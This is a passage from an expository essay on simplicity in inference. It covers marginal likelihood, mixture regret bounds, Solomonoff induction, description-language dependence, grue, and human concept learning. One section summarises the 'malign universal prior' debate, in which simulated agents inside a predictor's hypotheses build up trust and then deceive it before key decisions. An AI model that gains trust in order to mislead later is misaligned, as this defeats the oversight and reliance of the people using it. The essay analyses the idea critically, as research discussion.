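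To calculate the rival's marginal likelihood, we have to choose a prior for ε. If that prior gives the excess a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 50 seconds, the data favour relativity by about 28 to 1. With a standard deviation of 500 seconds, they favour it by nearly 200 to 1. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the standard deviation, which neither theory specifies.

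The example also shows that "simple" means something different here than it does in an Occam prior. Few people would say that general relativity is shorter to write down than Newton's law with an altered exponent. It is simpler only in that it concentrates its probability on fewer possible measurements. A learner could reasonably give relativity a lower prior because its description is long, and still find that its sharp prediction more than compensates.

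### Marginal likelihood and new data

MacKay's argument made the marginal likelihood a popular criterion for choosing among machine-learning models. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) objected in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the training data were under the prior, whereas someone choosing a trained model wants to know how well the posterior will predict new data.

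The two questions come apart because the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is a sum of predictions:

log p(D) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The early terms of the marginal likelihood score predictions made from almost no data, and they count as much as the late ones. A class with a vague prior does badly on these terms even if it learns quickly afterwards. For example, if the prior on the unknown mean of a normal distribution is already wide, making it ten times wider cuts the marginal likelihood to about a tenth, but the two priors give practically the same predictions after a few observations.

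This can give the worse predictor the higher marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, in which the higher frequencies were weaker. They compared a class with all nine frequencies to a class with only three, and gave every coefficient in both the same prior. With more than about 50 points, the nine-frequency class predicted the next point better, but the three-frequency class had the higher marginal likelihood until there were 297. At 100 points, the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the smaller class and 28.9 for the larger one.

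The problem in this case was the prior rather than the flexibility of the class. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency class a prior that kept the coefficients of the higher frequencies closer to zero, the class predicted well on both small and large samples.

They also tested 25 neural networks of different sizes on image classification. With a tight prior on the weights, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. With vague priors the correlation turned negative, although the choice of prior had little effect on accuracy. This result is harder to interpret because nobody can compute such a network's marginal likelihood exactly. Their approximation is based on only one solution and heavily penalises the number of parameters, so it may account for part of the negative correlation.

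The marginal likelihood can also overfit if the learner searches over priors after seeing the data, just as a lookup table matching the data would have the highest marginal likelihood if it counted as its own class. Lotfi and colleagues showed a less obvious case, in which they used a small neural network to set the centre of a prior over curves and trained the network to maximise the marginal likelihood. The resulting curve fitted the training points but made confident, poor predictions elsewhere.

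To partly remedy the underfitting, they proposed summing only the terms for predictions made after some initial data. In the wave example, leaving out the predictions for the first 85 points reversed the ranking, and the nine-frequency class scored 28.9 against 11.45 for the other.

Defenders of the marginal likelihood can reply that it does measure prediction of new data, but across many sample sizes instead of one. Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, had already proved that it is equivalent to a form of cross-validation that averages over every possible number of held-out points and every way of choosing them. That average includes cases in which the learner has hardly any training data, which explains the disagreement but does not remove it.

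Andreas Kirsch's *On Bayesian Model Selection* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) is a reply to Lotfi and colleagues. He argued that the competing criteria rank models the same way given enough data, though neural networks may need an impractically large amount, and that any of the criteria can fail with too little. In his linear-regression test with 500 training points, the marginal likelihood didn't identify the best of three models. A version that omits the early terms, with half the data held back, identified it only after about 400 points. He also noted that in the neural-network experiments, ordinary held-out loss tracked accuracy better than the proposed remedy did.

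The appropriate criterion depends on which losses matter. A learner who must predict from the first item onwards, and for whom every loss counts, should care about the whole sum, while someone who trains a model once and then uses it should care about the late terms. Lotfi and colleagues themselves accept the marginal likelihood for comparing fixed hypotheses, as in the Mercury example.

Another option is to keep the whole model instead of choosing between classes. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman says he prefers to do this once he has set up a model, perhaps shrinking some parts towards zero. The improved prior for the nine-frequency class and Wilson's penalty on the higher powers of a polynomial both did this.

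### The regret of a mixture

MacKay also notes that an ideal Bayesian learner predicts with a mixture, which averages the predictions of all the hypotheses according to their current weights, rather than choosing one model. A short proof shows that the mixture can predict only a limited amount worse than any single hypothesis.

Let wᵢ be the starting weight of hypothesis i, and Pᵢ(x) the probability it gives to the whole sequence x. The mixture gives the sequence the probability

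M(x) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(x).

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms: M(x) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x). Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Pᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, because the mixture assigns each new bit a probability equal to M of the sequence including that bit divided by M of the sequence before it, and the product of these fractions cancels to M(x). The first term on the right is the total log loss of hypothesis i. The mixture's regret relative to hypothesis i is therefore at most −log₂ wᵢ.

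Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, emphasises that this bound is a constant and holds on every sequence. It doesn't grow with the amount of data, and it doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true. In the running example, the mixture's total loss is 8.44 bits:

| Hypothesis | Its own loss (bits) | Mixture's regret (bits) | Upper bound on regret (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 16 | −7.56 | 1 |
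| Alternation | 6.45 | 1.99 | 2 |
| The matching table | 0 | 8.44 | 18 |

The regret relative to the coin is negative because the mixture predicted better than the coin did. But the mixture can never predict a whole sequence better than the best hypothesis in hindsight, because the probability it assigns to the sequence is a weighted average of the hypotheses' probabilities and cannot exceed the largest of them.

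The penalty on flexible models is also a regret. A model of a coin with unknown bias is a mixture of models with known biases. For 16 heads in 20 tosses, its Occam factor of 0.22 means that its loss was 2.2 bits higher than that of the best bias chosen in hindsight. A continuous prior gives no weight to any single exact bias, but it does give weight to a narrow band around 0.8, which fits almost as well as 0.8 itself.

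### Which competitors to match cheaply

The proof works for any starting weights that add up to no more than 1, regardless of the hypotheses' lengths. The hypotheses share this limited total much as bettors in a market share the starting wealth. Lowering the bound for one hypothesis by one bit requires doubling its weight, and if the weights already add up to 1, the extra weight has to come from other hypotheses.

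With an Occam prior, the regret bound for each hypothesis equals the length of its description. Choosing this prior therefore means choosing a small regret bound relative to hypotheses with short descriptions and accepting a larger one relative to the rest. A learner can make this choice without believing that the world is simple. It could equally give one lookup table a weight of 1/2 and guarantee a regret of at most 1 bit relative to that table. Even this odd prior favours hypotheses that are "short" in some code, because every prior corresponds to a code.

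In the running example, if all 65,538 hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound is 16 bits for each, and the mixture loses 15.98 bits on the sixteen observed bits. The Occam prior reduces that loss by about 7.5 bits. But it does better than equal weights only on sequences with four repeats or fewer, which are about 6% of all possible sequences. On the other 94% it does worse, though never by more than 0.42 bits. Whether the Occam prior is the better choice depends on how often the learner will meet sequences that alternate, which the bound does not measure.

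The choice matters less as data accumulate. A bound of 18 bits is more than one bit per prediction over 16 predictions, but less than 0.002 bits per prediction over 10,000. But for a hypothesis with a million-bit description, the bound guarantees no more than the fair coin does until the learner has made about a million binary predictions.

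## Solomonoff induction as a weighing of every program

The regret bound limits a learner's loss only relative to the hypotheses in its mixture. The running example left out some short rules that fit all sixteen bits exactly, such as one that prints 01010101 and then repeatedly appends the last eight bits with each bit flipped. To avoid leaving out anything useful, a learner could include every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed this method, now called Solomonoff induction, around 1960 and developed it in a 1964 paper.

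### From random input to a prediction

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that runs one fixed program. A universal Turing machine can run any program, which it reads as part of its input. The modern version of Solomonoff's theory uses machines that read input and write output one bit at a time and never erase their output.

Suppose someone feeds a universal machine the results of coin tosses. Any particular input of L bits has a probability of 2^−L. Some inputs make the machine print output that begins with the observed data x, and the total probability of this is

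M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where |p| is the length of input p, and the sum covers every p that is just long enough to make the machine print x. M is the universal prior. The predicted probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

A machine much simpler than a universal one can show how this works. Its programs are the codewords of the running example. If the input starts with 0, which stands for the coin, the machine copies the rest of the input to the output. If the input starts with 11, the machine prints the next sixteen bits as a lookup table and then copies whatever follows.

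If the input starts with 10, the machine has to turn input bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1 into output that alternates nine times in ten. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) describe a suitable decoder in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. It treats the remaining input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and gives each possible output a slice of that range as wide as the output's probability. It prints each bit as soon as the input has narrowed the number down to one slice. Under alternation, the slice for our sixteen bits runs from 0.3704 to 0.3819, a width of 0.0114, which is the likelihood calculated earlier.

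Random input starts with 10 a quarter of the time and then lands in this slice with probability 0.0114. Alternation therefore contributes its prior times its likelihood to M(x). The coin and the matching table contribute in the same way, so the machine predicts the 17th bit exactly as the Bayesian mixture did.

The shortest input that makes this machine print the sixteen bits is the ten-bit string 1001100000. On a universal machine, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. For prediction, theorists use a variant in which the output only has to begin with the string. Switching to another universal machine changes a string's complexity by at most a constant. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, M counts all the programs for x, not just the shortest. In the small example, the ten-bit input supplies about a third of the total.

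No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. To prove that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of these may run forever, and there is no general way to tell which.

A universal machine first reads a code for some other machine and then runs that machine on the rest of its input. M is therefore a mixture of all the distributions that such machines can produce from random input. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard weights as 2^−K(i), where K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of i, the distribution's number in a fixed list.

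### Dominance and convergence

Every computable hypothesis ν has a positive weight w in this mixture, so M(x) ≥ w·ν(x) for every x. This property is called dominance, and the regret bound of −log₂ w follows from it as before.

Suppose a program with weight 2^−100 generates the data without randomness. The learner's total loss then cannot exceed 100 bits, even on an endless sequence. The learner loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 100 times. Its probability for the correct bit must approach 1 as the sequence continues.

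Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sources in 1978. No prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probability, so the learner's expected excess loss on each bit is never negative. If these excesses add up to at most 100 bits, at most 10,000 predictions can have an expected excess above 0.01 bits. With probability 1, the learner's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

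The proof assumes a computable source, but the method can succeed on others. For example, a coin's bias could be a number that no program can calculate. M still includes the rule that estimates the bias from the counts of heads and tails, with ½ added to each count, so M's excess loss grows by only about ½ log₂ n bits over n tosses. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that Solomonoff induction may converge on some incomputable sources.

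Dominance also offers a way to avoid assuming anything about nature. People can only use prediction methods that they can compute. As Sterkenburg explains, a learner with constant regret relative to every computable predictor would do nearly as well as any method people could use, whatever the source of the data. But people could use this learner only if it were computable too.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

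In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Putnam argued that a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, then proved that no method can meet both conditions.

The proof takes any computable predictor and constructs a sequence that it predicts badly. Each step of the construction calculates the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and chooses a bit with probability 1/2 or less. The mixture in the running example, for instance, gives probability 0.898 to a 1 after sixteen bits, so the next bit would be a 0. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor has a loss of at least one bit at every step. Another computable predictor, which calculates the same sequence, has no loss.

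A mixture of all computable hypotheses detects every computable pattern, so it cannot be computable. The obstacle is that no program can list all the rules that always produce a probability without also including some that can run forever.

### Levin's weaker kind of computability

Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made Solomonoff's idea rigorous by including rules that may stop producing output. If a machine might stop after printing x, the probabilities of x0 and x1 can add up to less than the probability of x. A function that allows this shortfall is called a semi-measure.

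Levin also required only semi-computability, which is weaker than full computability. A function is semi-computable if a program can produce estimates that never decrease and that approach the true value, even if there is no way to tell how close they are. M is semi-computable because a computer can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add 2^−|p| to its estimate whenever it finds an input p that prints x.

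A program can list all the semi-computable semi-measures, and a suitably weighted mixture of them belongs to the same class. Putnam's construction doesn't work for this class, because someone who sees an estimate below 1/2 cannot know whether it will later rise above 1/2.

However, a prediction is a ratio of two values of M, and the estimates of both keep rising as the calculation runs. If the current estimates are 0.010 for x and 0.009 for x1, the predicted probability of a 1 is 90%. If the calculation then finds another program that adds 0.010 to x but nothing to x1, that probability falls to 45%. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the predictor is not even semi-computable, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof by contradiction.

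If the predictor's probabilities were semi-computable, we could start a sequence with 1s and keep raising the estimates of the probability of another 1 after each possible run length, until one exceeds 1/2. This must happen eventually, because an endless run of 1s is a computable pattern that the predictor learns. We could then end the run at that length with a 0, and repeat the process after each 0. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give more than 1/2 to the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts its guaranteed convergence.

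The predictor is therefore computable only in the limit. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right probability, but they may move away from it before they converge. Anyone who wants a prediction must stop the program at some point. If a computable rule determines when, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies again.

### Charging for running time

Kolmogorov complexity takes no account of how long a program runs. Levin proposed a measure that does, which adds the logarithm of the running time t to the length:

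Kt(x) = min (|p| + log₂ t),

where the minimum is over all programs that print x. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program.

The same trade-off gives a search method, usually called Levin search. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so shorter programs get more time. A 20-bit program that needs 1,024 steps and a 10-bit program that needs about a million both finish in phase 30. If the programs form a prefix code, the phases up to the 30th together take at most 2^31 steps, or about two billion. For problems whose answers are quick to check, Levin search is slower than the fastest program by only a constant factor, but that factor doubles with each bit of the program's length.

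In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the speed prior, which gives less weight to slow programs. Filan and colleagues show that it weights each program by roughly 2^(−2|p|)/t, and they propose a variant with weights of 2^(−|p|)/t. Under the variant, a program that takes n² steps to print n bits loses 2 log₂ n bits of weight for its running time, or about 40 bits when n is a million. The number of errors on a sequence that a fast program can generate may therefore grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length, whereas under M it stays below a constant.

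Both priors are computable, but the known methods are far too slow to be practical, taking exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. Filan and colleagues prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the sequence's length. Putnam's construction suggests why. If a fast algorithm could compute the predictions, a slightly slower one could generate a sequence that defeats them, which would contradict the guarantee, since it covers that sequence too. When the paper appeared, nobody knew whether Schmidhuber's version predicts random sources well.

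### Simplicity or dominance

Advocates present Solomonoff induction as an ideal solution to the problem of induction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, say that it completes the Bayesian framework, because the computable hypotheses cover essentially any conceivable natural environment. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, whose textbook is the standard work on Kolmogorov complexity, claim that it gives an "objective and absolute version" of Ockham's razor. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictor favours data with short descriptions and provably converges on the truth, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

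Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, replied that the proof of convergence doesn't depend on simplicity. He relied on a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that the predictors defined by random input on universal machines are exactly the mixtures of semi-computable hypotheses with semi-computable weights. Any such weights are enough for convergence, as long as none is zero. The predictor converges on computable sources because, like any Bayesian mixture, it converges on the hypotheses it contains. The proof therefore assumes that the source is computable and shows that the predictor will then succeed.

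In 2026 Sterkenburg added that the input doesn't have to come from fair coin tosses. Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten. A program of twenty 1s then has a probability of 12% and a program of three 0s has 0.1%, so the longer program gets more weight. Across all suitable universal machines, this biased input still defines the same class of predictors. Dominance guarantees convergence, while weighting by length affects how soon the learner converges on each source.

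Solomonoff suggested using the method as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two common defences of the method conflict. Advocates answer the objection that the predictor is incomputable by saying that people can use an approximation. They answer the objection that its predictions depend on the choice of universal machine by saying that the predictions eventually converge. But a computable approximation has no general guarantee of convergence, so advocates can't rely on both replies.

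Sterkenburg argues that the advice to approximate the ideal is nearly empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine and cut-off. This seems right, but a mixture of all programs up to a certain length and running time does keep part of the guarantee, since its regret relative to each of those programs is still bounded. The bound doesn't cover programs beyond the cut-off, and the mixture takes longer to run than any program it includes.

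### Agents inside the programs

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some short programs contain reasoning agents who could manipulate the universal prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the whole universe from its beginning and then locate the person. The second program would take vastly longer to run, but the laws of physics may be shorter to write down than the contents of a room. A program could also simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants have chosen to simulate ours.

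These inhabitants might realise that a short program describes their world, and that its output therefore influences anyone who predicts with M. They could make the output match our data so that the program gains weight, and then change the output just before an important decision. Until then, their program would lose no weight relative to an equally accurate one without agents. The convergence theorem allows this. A total excess loss of 100 bits leaves room for ten occasions on which the learner gives the actual outcome a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the theorem doesn't restrict when they occur.

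Xu estimates that a universe capable of producing such agents takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. He bases this on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules. By comparison, the observations behind an important decision might contain a million bytes. Even a good program without agents would need many bits to pick out a particular sensor in the universe, whereas the agents could work out which sensors matter.

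One objection is that a program that predicts well and then misleads must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu answers that the program needs no extra code for the deception, because the deception follows from the reasoning of the agents it simulates. These agents also cannot observe which features of their world the program outputs, so Xu suggests that they would try many likely ones at once.

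The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that agents inside a computable program can't compute M or simulate anyone who does. They could at most study people using a practical substitute, which would probably penalise slow programs, including the one containing the agents. With weights of 2^(−|p|)/t, for instance, running for 10^100 steps reduces a program's weight by a factor of 10^100, or about 332 bits. A commenter replied that agents can influence a process without simulating it in full, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will persuade it.

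Cole Wyeth had rejected Christiano's argument but reconsidered in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). M has no built-in assumption that the learner is part of the world it predicts, so it takes extra bits to specify that the data come from an inhabited planet rather than, say, the inside of a star. A hypothesis about agents who are interested only in decision-makers needs fewer of these bits, because that interest already implies much of the information. Wyeth also quotes Wei Dai's argument that if each simulation of our world takes about as many bits to locate as the original, a trillion simulations would together far outweigh it.

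But the agents' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants would also have to care about influencing worlds they can never visit. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". David Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), thinks a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction.

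The dispute depends on differences in program length that nobody knows how to calculate. Xu estimates that the agents gain a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits, by concentrating on important decisions made with a favourable version of the prior. But his figures for the length of the Game of Life's rules range from 6 to 96 bytes depending on the programming language, a difference of 720 bits. He uses the shortest, arguing that the agents would target learners whose language makes the agents' own universe simple.

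## How simplicity depends on the description language

The rules of the Game of Life have a length only relative to a programming language. Likewise, the hypotheses' lengths of 1, 2 and 18 bits in the running example come from one prefix code, and other codes are just as valid. Another code could use 0 for the matching table and put a 1 before the old codeword for every other description. The table would then take 1 bit, and the coin and alternation would each take one bit more than before.

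| Hypothesis | Bits to name it, original language | Total, original language | Bits to name it, altered language | Total, altered language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 17 | 2 | 18 |
| Alternation | 2 | 8.45 | 3 | 9.45 |
| The matching table | 18 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

In the altered language, the matching table has an 8.45-bit advantage and 99.7% of the posterior weight, and the probability of a 1 in 17th place drops from 0.898 to 0.501. This shift comes entirely from the prior, since the likelihoods are the same. A learner who designed this language after seeing the data would be cheating, but another learner could have started with it by luck, and nothing in the theory so far rules that out.

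### The invariance theorem

The usual defence is that the choice of language matters only up to a constant. Let K_U(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal machine U, and K_V(x) its complexity on another universal machine V. According to the invariance theorem, there is a number c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The proof uses an emulator, a string e that makes U behave like V. Such a string exists because U is universal. Given e followed by any program p, U outputs whatever V would output for p. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then e followed by p is a program for x on U, so K_U(x) ≤ |e| + K_V(x). Swapping U and V gives the opposite inequality with another emulator, and c is the length of the longer emulator. Neither emulator depends on x, so c doesn't either.

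The two languages in the table are too limited to be universal, but a similar relation holds between them. Putting a 1 in front of any description in the original language turns it into a description in the new one, so no hypothesis needs more than 1 extra bit in the new language. In the other direction, the largest increase is for the matching table, which needs 17 more bits in the original language than in the new one.

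A constant difference is negligible for long strings, so theorists usually pick an arbitrary universal machine and define complexity and the universal prior relative to it, as *Law without law* (2017) does.

The theorem has a counterpart for prediction. The altered mixture gives every sequence at least half the probability that the original mixture gives it, so its total loss is never more than 1 bit higher. On the sixteen observed bits its loss is much lower, 1.00 bits against 8.44, because it happened to start with half its weight on the right table. If the alternation continues, it then predicts worse than the original mixture. Its predictions stay close to even odds at first, and the alternation hypothesis overtakes the table only after ten more changes in a row.

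### What the theorem leaves open

Even if changing the description language changes lengths by at most a constant, it can change which of two descriptions is shorter. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) gives an example. In a programming language with operations for both addition and multiplication, a program that multiplies can be as short as one that adds. If the language has only addition, the multiplying program must first define multiplication, which makes it longer.

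A ranking is certain to stay the same under a change of language only if the gap is larger than the two constants combined. In the running example, alternation ranked first in the table by 9.55 bits, but the constants are 1 and 17, and their sum of 18 bits is enough to reverse the ranking.

Sterkenburg points out that for two machines fixed in advance, the complexities per symbol converge as the data grow, but if the data are fixed first, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* illustrates this with a string of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine gives this string a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine prints the string if its input starts with 0, and otherwise drops the initial 1 and runs the ordinary machine on the rest. This machine is also universal, but it gives the string a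 probability above 1/2.

Predictions can also differ indefinitely. If the source is computable, the predictors based on any two universal machines both converge to the true probabilities. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge with each other. The theorem therefore settles nothing about any particular finite data set, and learners only have finite data.

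### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

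Goodman argued that the definition of "grue" mentions a date only if one starts with "green" and "blue", so whether the word seems artificial depends on one's starting vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the definition of "green" is the one that mentions a date, because "green" means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

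In the running example, the equivalent of grue is the rule that alternates for sixteen bits and then repeats. Say that a bit "varies" if it differs from the previous bit, up to the 16th place, or repeats it, from the 17th on. A language with a word for this could use 2 bits to state that each bit varies with probability 0.9. The total would be 8.45 bits, the same as for alternation in the original language. In the new language, ordinary alternation needs an extra clause about the 17th place. More data can refute the rival rule, but someone can always construct another that switches later.

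### The search for a natural language

One proposal is to use the smallest universal machine. This excludes Müller's strange machine, which has a million random bits built into it. It also makes comparisons on large data sets fairly safe, because if two languages can emulate each other in a few hundred bits, a hypothesis that is at least a thousand bits shorter in one is also shorter in the other.

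The choice of description language still matters on small data sets, and choosing the smallest language requires a measure of size. One could count the states and symbols of a Turing machine, or measure the length of an interpreter in a language built entirely from functions, but the smallest language by one measure may not be the smallest by the other. A small machine may also need elaborate input. In 2007 Alex Smith proved that a Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal in an extended sense, but his proof requires the tape to start with an endless, non-repeating pattern. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a "most natural" machine. But they would have to go beyond the convergence theorem, which holds for all universal machines, and they would look much like arguments for a particular inductive bias.

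Instead of picking one machine, Müller tried to average over all of them, giving more weight to the natural ones. He thought that unnatural machines are hard to emulate. After a universal machine reads one bit of input, it may respond to the rest as a different universal machine would. Choosing the input bits by coin toss therefore produces a random walk from machine to machine. A single 1 leads from the machine with the built-in string to the ordinary machine, but getting back takes about a million specific bits. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine could be that machine's weight.

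Müller proved that no machine has a positive long-run share of the walk. He constructed an endless series of universal machines in which the i-th machine reads i bits and turns into the next machine unless all the bits are 0. The chance that a walk starting at the first machine never leaves the series is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%, so the walk can keep moving through slightly modified copies forever.

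Some smaller sets of machines do have stable weights, and averaging over them can remove some arbitrary preferences. For example, if a set includes an inverted version of every machine, which swaps 0s and 1s in the output, then 10111 and 01000 get the same probability. But Müller also showed that no such set is the uniquely natural one. We can apply any computable one-to-one relabelling of strings to the output of every machine in the set. The relabelled machines emulate one another exactly as the originals did, so their weights are the same, but different strings count as simple.

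Müller compares this to renaming the things that the strings describe. For instance, a description of a gas could list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. He concludes that every attempt to eliminate the dependence on language must fail. His theorems cover only his own construction, but the argument seems to extend to any method based only on how machines emulate one another, since relabelling leaves those relations unchanged. The relation between "green" and "grue" is symmetrical in the same way, so choosing between them requires other information, such as how people have used the words.

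Goodman's own solution relied on this kind of information. He proposed favouring words that were more "entrenched", meaning that they had a longer record of use in predictions. People have made many predictions with "green" and almost none with "grue".

Description length can partly justify this. The altered language of the running example saves 7.45 bits on one sequence but adds a bit to the learner's loss on every other 16-bit sequence, so the saving is gone after eight of them. A learner that meets many data sets can compare languages by total description length, just as it compares hypotheses. However, a good predictive record doesn't rule out grue, because before the date every correct prediction that something would be green was also a correct prediction that it would be grue.

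### Which concepts people find easy

If people prefer short descriptions in some mental language, that language should affect which concepts they learn easily. Jacob Feldman tested this in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) with Boolean concepts, which are categories defined by yes-or-no features. He measured a concept's complexity by counting how many times features appear in the shortest formula that defines it using only "and", "or" and "not". For example, "(a and b) or (a and not b)" reduces to "a", so its complexity is 1. "(a and b) or (not a and not b)" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4.

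Feldman started from a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Three binary features give eight possible objects, and the concepts that include exactly four of them fall into six types. People found the first type easiest, the second harder, the next three harder still and about equally difficult, and the sixth hardest. Feldman calculated the types' complexities as 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches this order exactly.

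He then tested 41 types with three or four features, in which the smaller group, either members or non-members, had two to four objects. The objects were pictures of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Each of 215 subjects saw all the amoebas on one screen, divided into members and non-members of a species, for 10 to 20 seconds, and then classified them one at a time. Accuracy fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the members. The two factors together explained 50% of the variance. The second may account for an old finding that "a and b" is easier to learn than "a or b", although the formulas are equally long. The members are the smaller group for "a and b", which includes one of the four possible combinations, but not for "a or b", which includes three.

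In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the study, Chater (2000) called Boolean complexity a measure of how natural a concept is, but asked how far the result would generalise. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) reported that an MDL account also predicted performance well on a wide range of regular and irregular two-dimensional concepts.

The match with the 1961 study is weaker than it looks, because Feldman found his formulas by heuristic methods and two of them are not the shortest possible. The formula "(not a and not c) or (not b and c)" describes his third type with 4 mentions instead of 6, and "(not a and (not b or not c)) or (not b and not c)" describes the fourth with 5. The third type then ties with the second, although people find the second easier.

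The measure also depends on which connectives the language includes. Feldman's sixth type, which people find hardest to learn, consists of the objects with an even number of the three features. If the language had a connective for "exactly one of these is true", the formula for this type would need only 3 mentions of features instead of 10. No concept that depends on all three features can have fewer, so the sixth type would be at least as simple as the third, fourth and fifth. For Feldman's results to support the view that people prefer short formulas, people's mental language must lack such a connective, or using it must take extra effort.

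### Simplicity as a principle of cognition

In *Simplicity: a unifying principle in cognitive science?*, Chater and Vitányi (2003) claimed much more broadly that the mind generally looks for the shortest description of its input. They cited evidence that patterns with short descriptions are easier to detect in noise and that structured material is easier to remember. They also used code length to explain how people interpret pictures. People see a small ellipse on a page as a small ellipse facing them, though it could also be the projection of a larger ellipse tilted at a steep angle. The tilted interpretation takes more bits because a steep angle has to be specified more precisely to produce the same image.

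Chater and Vitányi acknowledge two obstacles to testing the idea. Predictions about particular stimuli depend on how the mind represents them, and that is highly contentious. People may also prefer the simplest pattern they can find but miss a simpler one that exists. A psychologist can therefore explain many failed predictions by assuming a different representation or saying that people missed the simplest pattern, which makes the idea hard to refute.

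### Learning a language without corrections

Children seem to learn grammar mostly from correct sentences. English speakers can shorten "He is taller than she is" to "He's taller than she is", but not to "He is taller than she's". A child who believes that "is" can always contract will never hear a correct sentence that contradicts this rule. Some linguists have concluded that such restrictions must be innate.

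Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language Learning From Positive Evidence, Reconsidered*, replied that a preference for short descriptions can solve the problem. A grammar with the restriction takes more bits to state, but it doesn't waste probability on sentences that nobody says. It saves a few bits whenever the restriction applies, so over enough sentences the savings exceed the grammar's extra length.

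Several theorems limit the errors of an ideal learner who predicts with the universal prior. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the language as people speak it. Whenever the learner gives some probability to ungrammatical continuations, less remains for the words that can occur, which increases its loss. K limits the learner's total expected excess loss, so the total probability it gives to ungrammatical continuations is finite, even over endless speech. A similar theorem shows that the learner is expected to underestimate the probability of the actual next word by a factor of 100 or more at most K/5.2 times. These theorems assume speech without grammatical errors and a learner that no computer can fully implement.

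The bounds depend on the description language through K. If K is a million bits, the second theorem allows about 190,000 large underestimates. A mental language suited to grammar would make K smaller, so the theorems leave open the question of what is innate. Hsu and colleagues say that the choice of description language is crucial for learning in practice. They suggest that people share a mental language, and that natural languages fit it well because earlier generations used it to learn and speak them.

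To get practical estimates of learning time, Hsu and Chater compared pairs of grammars with and without a particular restriction. They used a large collection of English texts to calculate how much exposure a learner would need before the restriction saved as many bits in encoding the language as it added to the grammar. The estimates ranged from months to more than a lifetime. In a later test, 200 native speakers judged grammatical and ungrammatical versions of 15 constructions. They distinguished the two versions more sharply when the estimated learning time was shorter, with a correlation of 0.67. Frequency alone may explain part of this, because common constructions have shorter estimated learning times and would be more familiar to almost any kind of learner.

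### Ease of processing

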